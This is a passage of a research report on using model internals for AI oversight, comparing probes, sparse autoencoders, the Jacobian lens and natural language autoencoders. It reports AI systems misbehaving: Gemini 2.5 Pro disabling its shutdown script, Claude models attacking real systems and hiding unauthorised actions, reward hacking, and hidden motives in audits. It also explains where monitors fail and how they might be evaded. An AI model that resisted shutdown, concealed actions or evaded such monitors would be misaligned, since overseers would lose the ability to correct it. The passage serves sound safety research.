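Nanda acknowledges that these are intuitions. When he wrote, he didn't know whether a new probe would work on a model trained against an old probe, or whether the techniques would achieve anything existing methods couldn't.

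A comment on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* suggests a more cautious use of internals. Developers would monitor a measure of reward hacking during training and stop when it rose. They would then find the training exercises responsible, fix the loopholes, and resume training from a version of the model saved before the problem began. The measure would never enter the reward, so training would not directly reward the model for evading it. Cheating that the measure missed could still survive by chance, but the developers would have corrected a cause of the failure while keeping the measure mostly independent of training.

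### The unread part of the gradient

Critics of intentional design doubt that anyone can interpret enough of a gradient to choose safely which parts to apply. In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a LessWrong discussion that Satya Benson started, one commenter argues that decomposing the gradient helps only if developers can identify and correctly interpret every component, because otherwise the training pressure moves into the parts they don't understand.

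In the invented case, the third entry receives a larger average push than either of the others, but it doesn't appear in the list because no feature describes it. Ordinary training lets that push through too, so missing it doesn't by itself make intentional design worse. The danger comes from removing the readable form of a lesson while the data still rewards the lesson. The model may then learn it in an unreadable form, and it will look from the list as if the filter worked. The objection is therefore very strong against simple subtraction and weaker against methods that reduce the incentive, provided they actually reduce it.

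Goodfire acknowledges related problems. A feature's meaning can drift as training changes the model, which would make its label out of date. Features may also split a concept into pieces. For example, models often arrange the days of the week in a ring, but an autoencoder may give each day its own feature. McGrath points out that a developer who wants to change how a model treats days gains little by adjusting the Monday feature and then waiting for Tuesday to appear in the data.

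### Separate tools for training and testing

Using internals in training could also undermine the held-out check. Goodfire replies that developers could train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another. Training tools need to use little compute because they run on every example, so sparse autoencoders would suit that stage. The final test happens once, so it can use far more compute. For this test, McGrath suggests AI agents that investigate a model at length, or activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

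This is more specific than a general promise to hold some probes back, and the difference in cost gives developers a practical reason to keep the tools separate. But McGrath accepts that the tools can't be fully independent if they all rely on the same assumption about how networks store concepts. He is more hopeful about oracles and agents because they can express more complicated relationships than a sparse autoencoder, and so might find information that the autoencoder can no longer detect after training.

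He calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they "would need to be extensively tested" before use in training a frontier model. The standard he gave on the podcast is that investigators should be able to audit a model at least as well after intentional design as without it, unless the problems they were looking for are gone. He proposed auditing games with planted flaws as one way to test this.

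### The commercial interest

Goodfire has a financial stake in the answer. It published McGrath's essay on 5 February 2026, the day it announced a new funding round. The round raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Balsam said that Goodfire's contracts start at seven figures and that the company hopes to let customers specify how a model should behave and receive one that does.

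One commenter on Nanda's post could not see how investors expected to earn back such a valuation unless Goodfire helped to train frontier models. Nanda doubted that this was the plan. He wrote that there are only about five possible customers and that a leading laboratory could reproduce the work for perhaps $25 million or less. He also expected the difficulty of changing a laboratory's training software to delay adoption, but another commenter thought the changes would take a few days. If that is right, this difficulty would do little to prevent a company from adopting the technique before anyone has tested it properly.

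McGrath said that Goodfire holds back some results, partly for commercial reasons and partly so that it can retreat if a method proves dangerous. Both reasons are understandable, but secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether a method damages the tools people use to find misbehaviour. Balsam offered the reassurance that Goodfire also sells monitoring, so making models impossible to monitor would destroy part of its own business. That gives the company a commercial reason to protect the monitors its customers pay for, but less of one to protect a check that only an outside auditor would use.

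## The case for choosing by measured results

People who want to keep a check out of training and people who want to use internals to guide training both assume that the tools work. Supporters of a third view test that assumption first. They choose whichever method does a particular job best, whether it reads the network or changes it, and they require any method that uses internals to beat simpler ones, such as rewriting the prompt or reading what the model wrote.

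The interpretability team at Google DeepMind adopted this position after several years of trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, working out what every part does and how the parts combine. The team announced the change on 1 December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Much of the reasoning came from its disappointment with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### What sparse autoencoders could do

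The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. Researchers compared SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt an activation from a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of that year.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting when a user asks a chatbot for something harmful. They used Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small Google model, and 4,046 training prompts. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, text designed to trick a model into complying. Other prompts looked harmful but only asked the model to count the words in a harmful text. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training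 data.

The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage on the new prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use every entry of an activation, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few SAE features should rely on relevant concepts, such as danger or violence.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

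The researchers also trained linear probes on the activations that the SAEs had rebuilt, to see whether the SAEs were losing information.

| | Training prompts | Test prompts of the same kind | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of linear probe on original activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Drop when the probe reads the original SAE's version | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Drop when it reads the chat-trained SAE's version | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

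The drop was at least 16 times as large on new prompts as on familiar ones. The SAEs had therefore discarded information that mattered most for unfamiliar attacks, which are the ones a monitor most needs to catch. Smith and colleagues could not tell why. The SAEs may have missed or blurred the relevant concepts, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts.

SAEs did help to clean the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Removing such clues also helped the linear probe, so the comparison slightly understates the value of SAEs. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could detect such flaws too. They write in their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they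 were repeatedly "tricked by promising results", which disappeared once they looked hard for a strong simple method to compare with.

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, thought detection was a poor test of SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes, because the experiment tests whether detectors work better when they depend on only a few concepts. He thinks most of interpretability's value lies in cases where nobody can collect data that isolates the thought in question. For example, a model might report what it believes or what it thinks the user believes. When the two agree, a correct answer can't show which one the model is reporting.

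Nanda replied that the team had changed course for more reasons than this one experiment. SAEs had failed at several tasks, including unlearning, and their few successes seemed contrived or involved discovering something unexpected. In his talk he said SAEs are good for generating hypotheses when people don't know what is happening in a model. When people already know which concept they want to detect or change, SAEs do worse than "dumb things like steering vectors and linear probes". An overseer might therefore use an SAE to look for an unknown failure, then a probe to monitor for it.

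### How the team chooses a task

Before the announcement, Robert Wiblin had introduced an interview with Nanda by saying that the most ambitious vision for the field was probably dead. Google DeepMind does not go that far, but it lists several obstacles. When a researcher switches off one component, others may compensate, which hides what the first one did. Current models also reason at length, use tools and choose words partly at random, so an explanation of one pass through the network covers only a small part of a decision.

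The team had meanwhile seen partial understanding produce useful results. In its main example, Anthropic researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to recognise a safety test, using only a vector made from one pair of prompts. They steered the model only during an audit, so this counts as passive interpretability in this report.

The team now starts with what it calls a North Star, an aim that would help make advanced AI safe, such as finding hidden goals in future models. It then chooses a proxy task that researchers can measure on current models. For hidden goals, one group trains a goal into a model and a second group tries to discover it without being told what it is. A proxy task is suitable if success would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the North Star. Researchers can also begin by exploring whatever interests them, but the team tries to check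 after about two weeks whether the work has led to something testable.

Researchers should first try the methods that take the least effort, including prompting, probes, steering and reading the chain of thought. They should also be able to describe a successful result without interpretability jargon. A label that suggests a feature represents evaluation awareness is weaker evidence than showing that a steering vector makes the model more likely to blackmail someone.

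The team followed this advice when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving maths problems on a computer that would switch off before the work was finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

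The researchers found a cause, corrected it and checked the correction without reading or changing any activations. But the result may not apply to other models. Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

In a companion post, Google DeepMind applies the same standard to using model internals in training. The baseline is "just get better data", so internals are most promising where better data is unavailable. In one project the team supervised, every training example contained a misleading cue, and the researchers had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. They first tried removing unwanted directions from the gradients, which failed, as it had for McGrath at Goodfire. Removing unwanted concepts from the activations during training worked better.

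Success at such a task does not show that the method is good for oversight. Anyone choosing by results would also have to check whether probes still work on the trained model. Otherwise, the comparison would favour intervention by ignoring one of its main drawbacks.

Plausible explanations also need checking before they count as results. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) refers to a study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it had not corrected for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, SAEs and even causal tests can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each finding against explicit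 alternatives. Comparing a finding with results from a random network can show whether it reflects anything the model learned, and comparing it with results from a simpler method shows whether the more complicated tool was needed.

### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. It had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team now concentrates more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words, and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

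One reason is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute also warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

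Google DeepMind had partly moved away from complicated tools because simple ones, such as reading the chain of thought, worked so well. Lindsey's argument implies that such a comparison can go out of date, because written reasoning explained Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour but would explain much less about a model that worked out the same problem silently. A developer who chooses tools by their results therefore has to repeat the comparison on new models, since white-box monitors could outperform simpler tools on a later model even if they did worse on an earlier one.

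Another reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators of these incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation influenced the decision, and they need to explain their findings to the public. Google DeepMind also prioritizes such investigations, because a model that schemes requires a very different response from one that is merely confused.

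Most of this work involves reading models, but Anthropic's team chose the work because of the problems it now faces. A team with different problems could apply the same standard and choose a different balance between reading models and intervening in them.

Lindsey's team has also been more cautious about letting a measured task guide research. Google DeepMind reports that Lindsey finds such tasks useful for a final check but not very helpful along the way. In the Sonnet audit, the researchers could reasonably look for a vector that made the model less aware of being tested. But if they had chosen the vector that produced the most misbehaviour, they could no longer have learned anything about the model from the rate of misbehaviour. Researchers who choose by results therefore still need some results that they didn't use to make the choice.

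### What a short-term task can miss

A tool can do well on a proxy task and still fail at the real one. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that notices only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception by a more capable model. The team proposes to keep looking for ways in which a task differs from its goal, and to replace the task when it no longer tracks that goal. This is good practice, but researchers can only test for differences they have thought of.

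Hidden failures are especially hard to rule out by testing. Suppose a tool finds all 20 flaws that testers planted in a set of models. A tool that misses 14% of such flaws would still have about a 5% chance of finding all 20, so the result does not exclude a miss rate that high. The result is even weaker evidence about flaws unlike the planted ones. Full understanding of a network would in principle give stronger assurance, because someone who knew what every part did could check that none concealed a failure.

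*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, posted four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, defends that goal. It argues that understanding a model's mechanisms can make it much easier to find out what is really going on, and that researchers are finding explanations that are simpler and more faithful to the network. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to making interpretability compete with black-box methods, arguing that research on internals has burdens those methods avoid, so the work that survives may be whatever scores well, even if it produces little understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* added that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to succeed within ten years.

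Google DeepMind's researchers concede part of this. They disagree among themselves about how much basic science to do, and they want some people to keep working towards full understanding as one bet among several. But they would judge that work by what it lets people do, and they would welcome a complicated method that demonstrably worked. They also reply that a task can measure understanding itself, as when investigators search for a planted goal. Another commenter argued more generally that partial progress could greatly reduce the risk from AI even if nothing "solves" alignment.

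To address hidden failures, the team's companion post proposes the more modest goal of gathering evidence about a single incident instead of trying to prove that a model is aligned. This makes sense for investigations, since one well-supported explanation can justify action. It is less helpful to a developer deciding whether to release a model that nobody has caught misbehaving. Monitors and evaluations can make a hidden failure less likely, but they can't rule one out. Full understanding might not rule one out either, because no person could hold all the details of a large network in mind, and one unexamined mechanism could make the explanation wrong.

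Nick Cammarata of Goodfire is more hopeful about how much people can understand. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one well-known image model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata believes people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though he calls his overall account a working hypothesis. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in this work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire.

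testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, finds the evidence interesting but points out that outsiders don't know whether the techniques apply to leading laboratories' models, whose architectures are secret. If they do, full understanding is a better bet than Google DeepMind judged it to be. But a model could still hide a failure in the way thousands of individually readable neurons work together. The test that SAEs failed would therefore be a fair one here too: whether reading the neurons lets people catch harmful requests that a linear probe misses.

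## Whether reading internals reveals failures that outputs hide

Reading a model's internals adds to oversight only if it reveals something that the model's outputs (its answers, its actions and any written reasoning) don't. Transformer's news report *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an example from tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The model added code to a file to give itself access it wasn't supposed to have, then removed the traces and described the removal as innocent tidying. A tool that translates activations into words labelled the same step "cleanup to avoid detection".

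The forbidden change was visible in the model's actions, so people could have found the failure without reading its internals. Reading them added a motive that contradicted the model's own account. Motives matter when people choose a correction, but people can't check a motive as directly as a change to a file. How much they should trust the tool's description of the motive therefore depends on how the tool produced it.

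### Four ways to read an activation

A linear probe needs labelled examples of whatever it should detect. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a common version that averages over a text. If the text has n tokens, with activations h₁ to hₙ at a chosen layer, then:

score = (w · h₁ + w · h₂ + … + w · hₙ) ÷ n + b

Training adjusts only the weights w and the offset b. A logistic function turns the score into a probability p between 0 and 1, and the probe raises an alarm if p exceeds a threshold that its builders choose. Training minimises −log(p) on positive examples and −log(1 − p) on negative ones, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. The loss on a positive example is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.01. Probes need very little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway, but they can target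 only failures that somebody has thought to label.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It converts an activation h into a list of feature strengths f, then uses them to build a copy of h:

f = ReLU(E × h + c)

copy = D × f + d

loss = squared distance between h and its copy + λ × sum of the feature strengths

E and D are learned matrices, c and d are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. The first part of the loss, the reconstruction term, penalises inaccurate copying. The second, the sparsity term, penalises using many features at once, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses.

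A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to minimise its squared error plus λ times the total strength of its active features, and lowering one term can raise the other. In a made-up example, ten features at strength 0.5 copy an activation exactly, while two features at strength 1.5 copy it with a squared error of 0.15. If λ is 0.1, the exact copy has a loss of 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the rough copy has a loss of 0.15 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.45. Training therefore favours the rough copy, which discards some information, and this may be part of the reason that SAEs did worse than linear probes in Google DeepMind's tests. People must also work out what each feature means, usually from the texts that activate it most.

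The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, gives a list of words instead. The idea in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is to ask which words a model would become more likely to write, now or later, if someone nudged an activation slightly. A Jacobian is a table of such sensitivities. Each entry gives the change in one number at the final layer for a small change in one number at an earlier layer. The researchers average these tables over a thousand prompts, and over every pair of an earlier token and a later one:

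J = average of (change in final-layer activation ÷ change in activation at this layer)

word scores = softmax(U × norm(J × h))

The model itself uses the matrix U to turn its final activation into a score for every token. The norm step rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because J is an average over many contexts, the top words are those the activation tends to make the model output in general, even if they never appear in the current reply.

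When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the reply. In safety tests, it showed "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic", though the model's outputs mentioned none of them. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick".

The lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, attribute some of the noise to the averaging, which gives erratic positions the same weight as the rest. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a separate table to each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they call this result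 preliminary. A single word can still be ambiguous, since "fake" might reflect a suspicion of being tested or an opinion about a document in the prompt.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer V, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation:

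description = V(h)

loss = average squared distance between h and R(description)

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient training. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a description that leads to a smaller error. To measure progress, the researchers compare the loss with the error from guessing the average activation every time:

variance explained = 1 − (loss ÷ error from guessing the average)

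A score of 0 means the description is no better than that guess, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Both copies are first trained on another Claude model's summaries of text, which brings the score to about 0.3 or 0.4. The finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their reconstructions still miss at least a fifth of the variation.

The loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code that looks like English but means something else. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

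### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the cause was not obvious. NLA descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language long before it switched, and often before the prompt gave any plausible clue. In the Russian example, the prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced vodka with champagne.

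This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The evidence is strong because the researchers used the reading to make a prediction they could check without using the NLA again.

In another case, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces the influence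 of SAE features, also supported the finding that the model had computed 491 early.

The audit's main finding concerned evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model with this awareness may behave better than it would in real use, and researchers usually notice only if the model mentions it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each transcript and generated a description at each one. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found a reference to testing in any of the 50 descriptions.

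Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how often its method for reading a model's internals found signs that the model suspected a test. The rate was 16% in a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, against less than 1% of ordinary conversations with Claude. It exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. To estimate the rate of false alarms, the paper also applied the method to 50 transcripts of real programming work at Anthropic. The method flagged two (4%), both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

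The higher rates are much more convincing than the 5% cutoff. With only 50 transcripts, a measured rate of 4% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Small errors also accumulate over the 50 tokens checked in each transcript. If one description in a thousand mentioned testing by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 5% of transcripts would contain at least one. A rate of 6% might therefore be only noise, but noise of this size can't easily explain 26%.

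The researchers also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The method can also miss awareness that appears in the model's replies. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, the model's replies mentioned suspicions more often than the NLA detected them, apparently because the 50 tokens seldom came from the relevant part of a long reply. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing evaluations than for estimating how often the model recognises one.

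### Invented descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false details. When Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another named a specific Korean historical record when the text was about Korean records in general. The rate of such errors did not fall as the NLA's training continued.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more accurate than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several tokens. They learned this from claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. Claims about what a model suspected or intended can't be checked this way, so the same patterns may not hold for them.

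The verbalizer is also a full language model and can draw its own conclusions. An activation might encode only that a prompt contains an unusual dilemma and a conveniently placed secret. The verbalizer could infer that this looks like a test and include that in its description, even if the original model hadn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that working from one activation, without the rest of the conversation, makes such inferences harder, but they call this speculation. A linear probe or SAE is much less able to add information that isn't in the activation, though it may miss information that isn't stored along a simple direction.

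In one test, researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a line of code suggesting that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA descriptions did mention it. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a vector, and added that vector at one token. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. This suggests that the descriptions had identified a reason that affected the answer, at least in this artificial case. The behaviour depended heavily on small details of the prompt and did not seem to recur in Anthropic's public service.

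In a larger test, AI auditors examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Its trainers had first shown it documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in the systems that score AI answers. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor succeeded if it traced such habits to the model's knowledge of the scoring biases.

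Without access to the training data, auditors won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the motive that connected the habits. The NLA was trained only on generic text, so what it revealed must already have been in the model.

The comparison favours NLAs, but more than five in six audits that used them still failed. An NLA trained on a later layer described individual biases without the motive behind them, so an auditor who picked the wrong layer would have missed the motive. When auditors could search the early training data, which included the documents about the study, they usually found the answer without help, and the NLA added nothing. The researchers had also adjusted the scoring rules to give credit for evidence from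 the model's internals. This was reasonable for their purpose, but the win rates depend partly on that choice.

### Monitors that run all the time

An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so nobody can run one over everything a model does, but probes can run continuously. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) reported that three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, hacked the reward in 50% to 96% of their attempts at three common benchmarks for AI agents. Its definition of reward hacking is much broader than breaking into a grader, and includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution despite instructions to solve the problem independently.

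Goodfire's researchers compared average activations on simple, artificial examples of code and found a direction that accompanies reward hacking. They then searched for internet text that strongly activated it and found a passage about computers built to be fast only during speed tests and another about an image system that hid information it would need later, among others. The direction therefore seems to represent something more general than a pattern in the code examples. But these passages describe cheating, so a monitor based on the direction might also respond when a model discusses a cheat and decides against it.

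Goodfire reports that its probes caught reward hacking that a language model missed when reading the written reasoning, and that they worked on tasks well beyond their training data. The size of that advantage depends on how often the probes raise false alarms, because a probe that flagged every attempt would also catch everything the language model missed. On these benchmarks, such a probe would be right at least half the time. A fair comparison would set both monitors to the same false-alarm rate and count what each one misses.

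If the probes are accurate, a developer could use them to pause an attempt or to find the faulty training exercises that reward cheating. The second use resembles the cautious proposal to fix those exercises while keeping the measure out of the reward.

Google already uses probes in Gemini to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. The failure would be Gemini giving that help, but the evidence is in the user's request rather than hidden in the network. Kramár and colleagues compared their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that read the same requests. Both missed 8.58% of short attack requests. The probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and Flash 0.3%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. A combined system that sent Flash only the 8% of requests the probe was uncertain about had a lower error than either alone, though the error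 bars were wide.

The main benefit of reading internals in this case is that it takes less compute. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the probes also seemed to pick up signals that separate text classifiers missed, so combining the two could be more robust than using either alone. The study used a shadow deployment, which processes real traffic without affecting users, to test a system whose first stage was a probe.

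Probes can also fail when they are used in conditions that differ from their training. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short requests, because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested these probes on requests that often ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts wrongly flagged |
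|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The ordinary linear probe looked adequate on short requests but was almost useless on long ones. It averages over all tokens, so a strong local signal has little effect on the score of a long request. Taking the highest running average fixed this but produced many false alarms, since a long text has more places where something harmless can score highly. The selected probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest. It avoided most of the misses and false alarms without any training on long requests.

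### What internals added to a real investigation

In September 2026 Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the environment a simulation.

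In July, Anthropic concluded from this reasoning that the model attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. The later assessment says the company should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's statements.

Most of the evidence for this change came from behaviour. Investigators showed each tool result from the incident to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the earlier conversation, and the copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. When the investigators reran the model from points just before the attack, with stronger signs that it was on the real internet, it acknowledged the possibility more often but carried on. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was real stopped the original plan every time.

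Anthropic then applied NLAs to 234 actions for which the model had explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning. In 44 of them, or 19%, the NLA descriptions included a signal that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text raised the question. A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. It detected signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions where the model called the environment simulated, against 8.2% in comparison text.

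Anthropic regards these results as only weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express. One reason for caution is that some NLA descriptions have a benign interpretation. When the investigators questioned the model partway through the attack, the descriptions for about 4% of its reassuring answers contained repeated signs of rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so the description may just summarise the text.

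Anthropic got a different result from the internals of an unreleased research model that had also broken into real systems after deciding that the internet was a replica. Apart from one passage in which the model seemed to be building excuses to continue, Anthropic found no sign of an unspoken belief that the environment was real. In a third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack, so investigators did not need to read its internals to learn this.

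Anthropic still trusts a model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than its interpretability results, because researchers have more experience with the first two kinds of evidence. In the Mythos 5 case, the internal readings supported a suspicion that the behavioural experiments had already established with stronger evidence.

The case also shows why better readings of model internals would be valuable. Anthropic tested whether an existing monitor, a language model that reads transcripts, would have caught the attack. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the written reasoning and about 50% when investigators removed that reasoning, which had led the monitor to judge that the actions could do no real harm. Lindsey also reported that newer models solve more problems without written reasoning. Both findings increase the need for internal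 evidence, but they don't make that evidence more reliable.

### A probe can measure the wrong thing

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the way researchers train a truth probe can make it work perfectly when a model is honest but fail when the model lies. This failure could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model has learned to hide the truth from the probe.

Jayabahu used a game in which a model learns a secret bit. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival.

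| Audience | True bit | Answer the game requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The truth and the required answer always match in the ally rows, so the data from those rows alone doesn't determine which of the two a probe learns to detect. A probe that learns the required answer will rank every case backwards when scored as a truth probe on the rival rows, where the two are always opposite.

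A version of Gemma 2 9B, trained with reinforcement learning to play the game, lied to rivals every time. At its final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. The activations still contained the information, since a probe with no information would score about 0.5 and this one ranked the cases almost perfectly in reverse. As a detector of the required answer, it would score 0.994. A new probe that Jayabahu trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

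Reversing the first probe's score would not fix it, because the probe already ranks conversations with allies correctly. Fixing it requires labelled examples of lying, which researchers seldom have for a model whose deception they haven't yet discovered. Marks raised a similar problem about distinguishing a model's beliefs from its representation of the user's beliefs.

Retraining a probe can also create a false alarm. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B several versions of an instruction to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. When he trained a new probe for each version, the AUROC on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which looks as if some instructions made the model hide the truth. A single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. In the most extreme case, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986 on the same conversations, though both were perfect on allies. A developer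 who retrains a probe after each stage of training could therefore mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model.

The experiment's prompt stated the secret bit, so the successful probe may have read a stored copy of the prompt, and Jayabahu does not claim that the model used this information. The successful probe also had about twice as many training examples as the first. Other studies of probes that score below chance may have found real hiding, but showing this would require ruling out the confusion between truth and the required answer.

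### Rare failures

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the failure is rare enough. The share of its alarms that are correct depends on the failure rate r, the detector's catch rate c and its false-alarm rate a:

share of alarms that are correct = (r × c) ÷ [(r × c) + (1 − r) × a]

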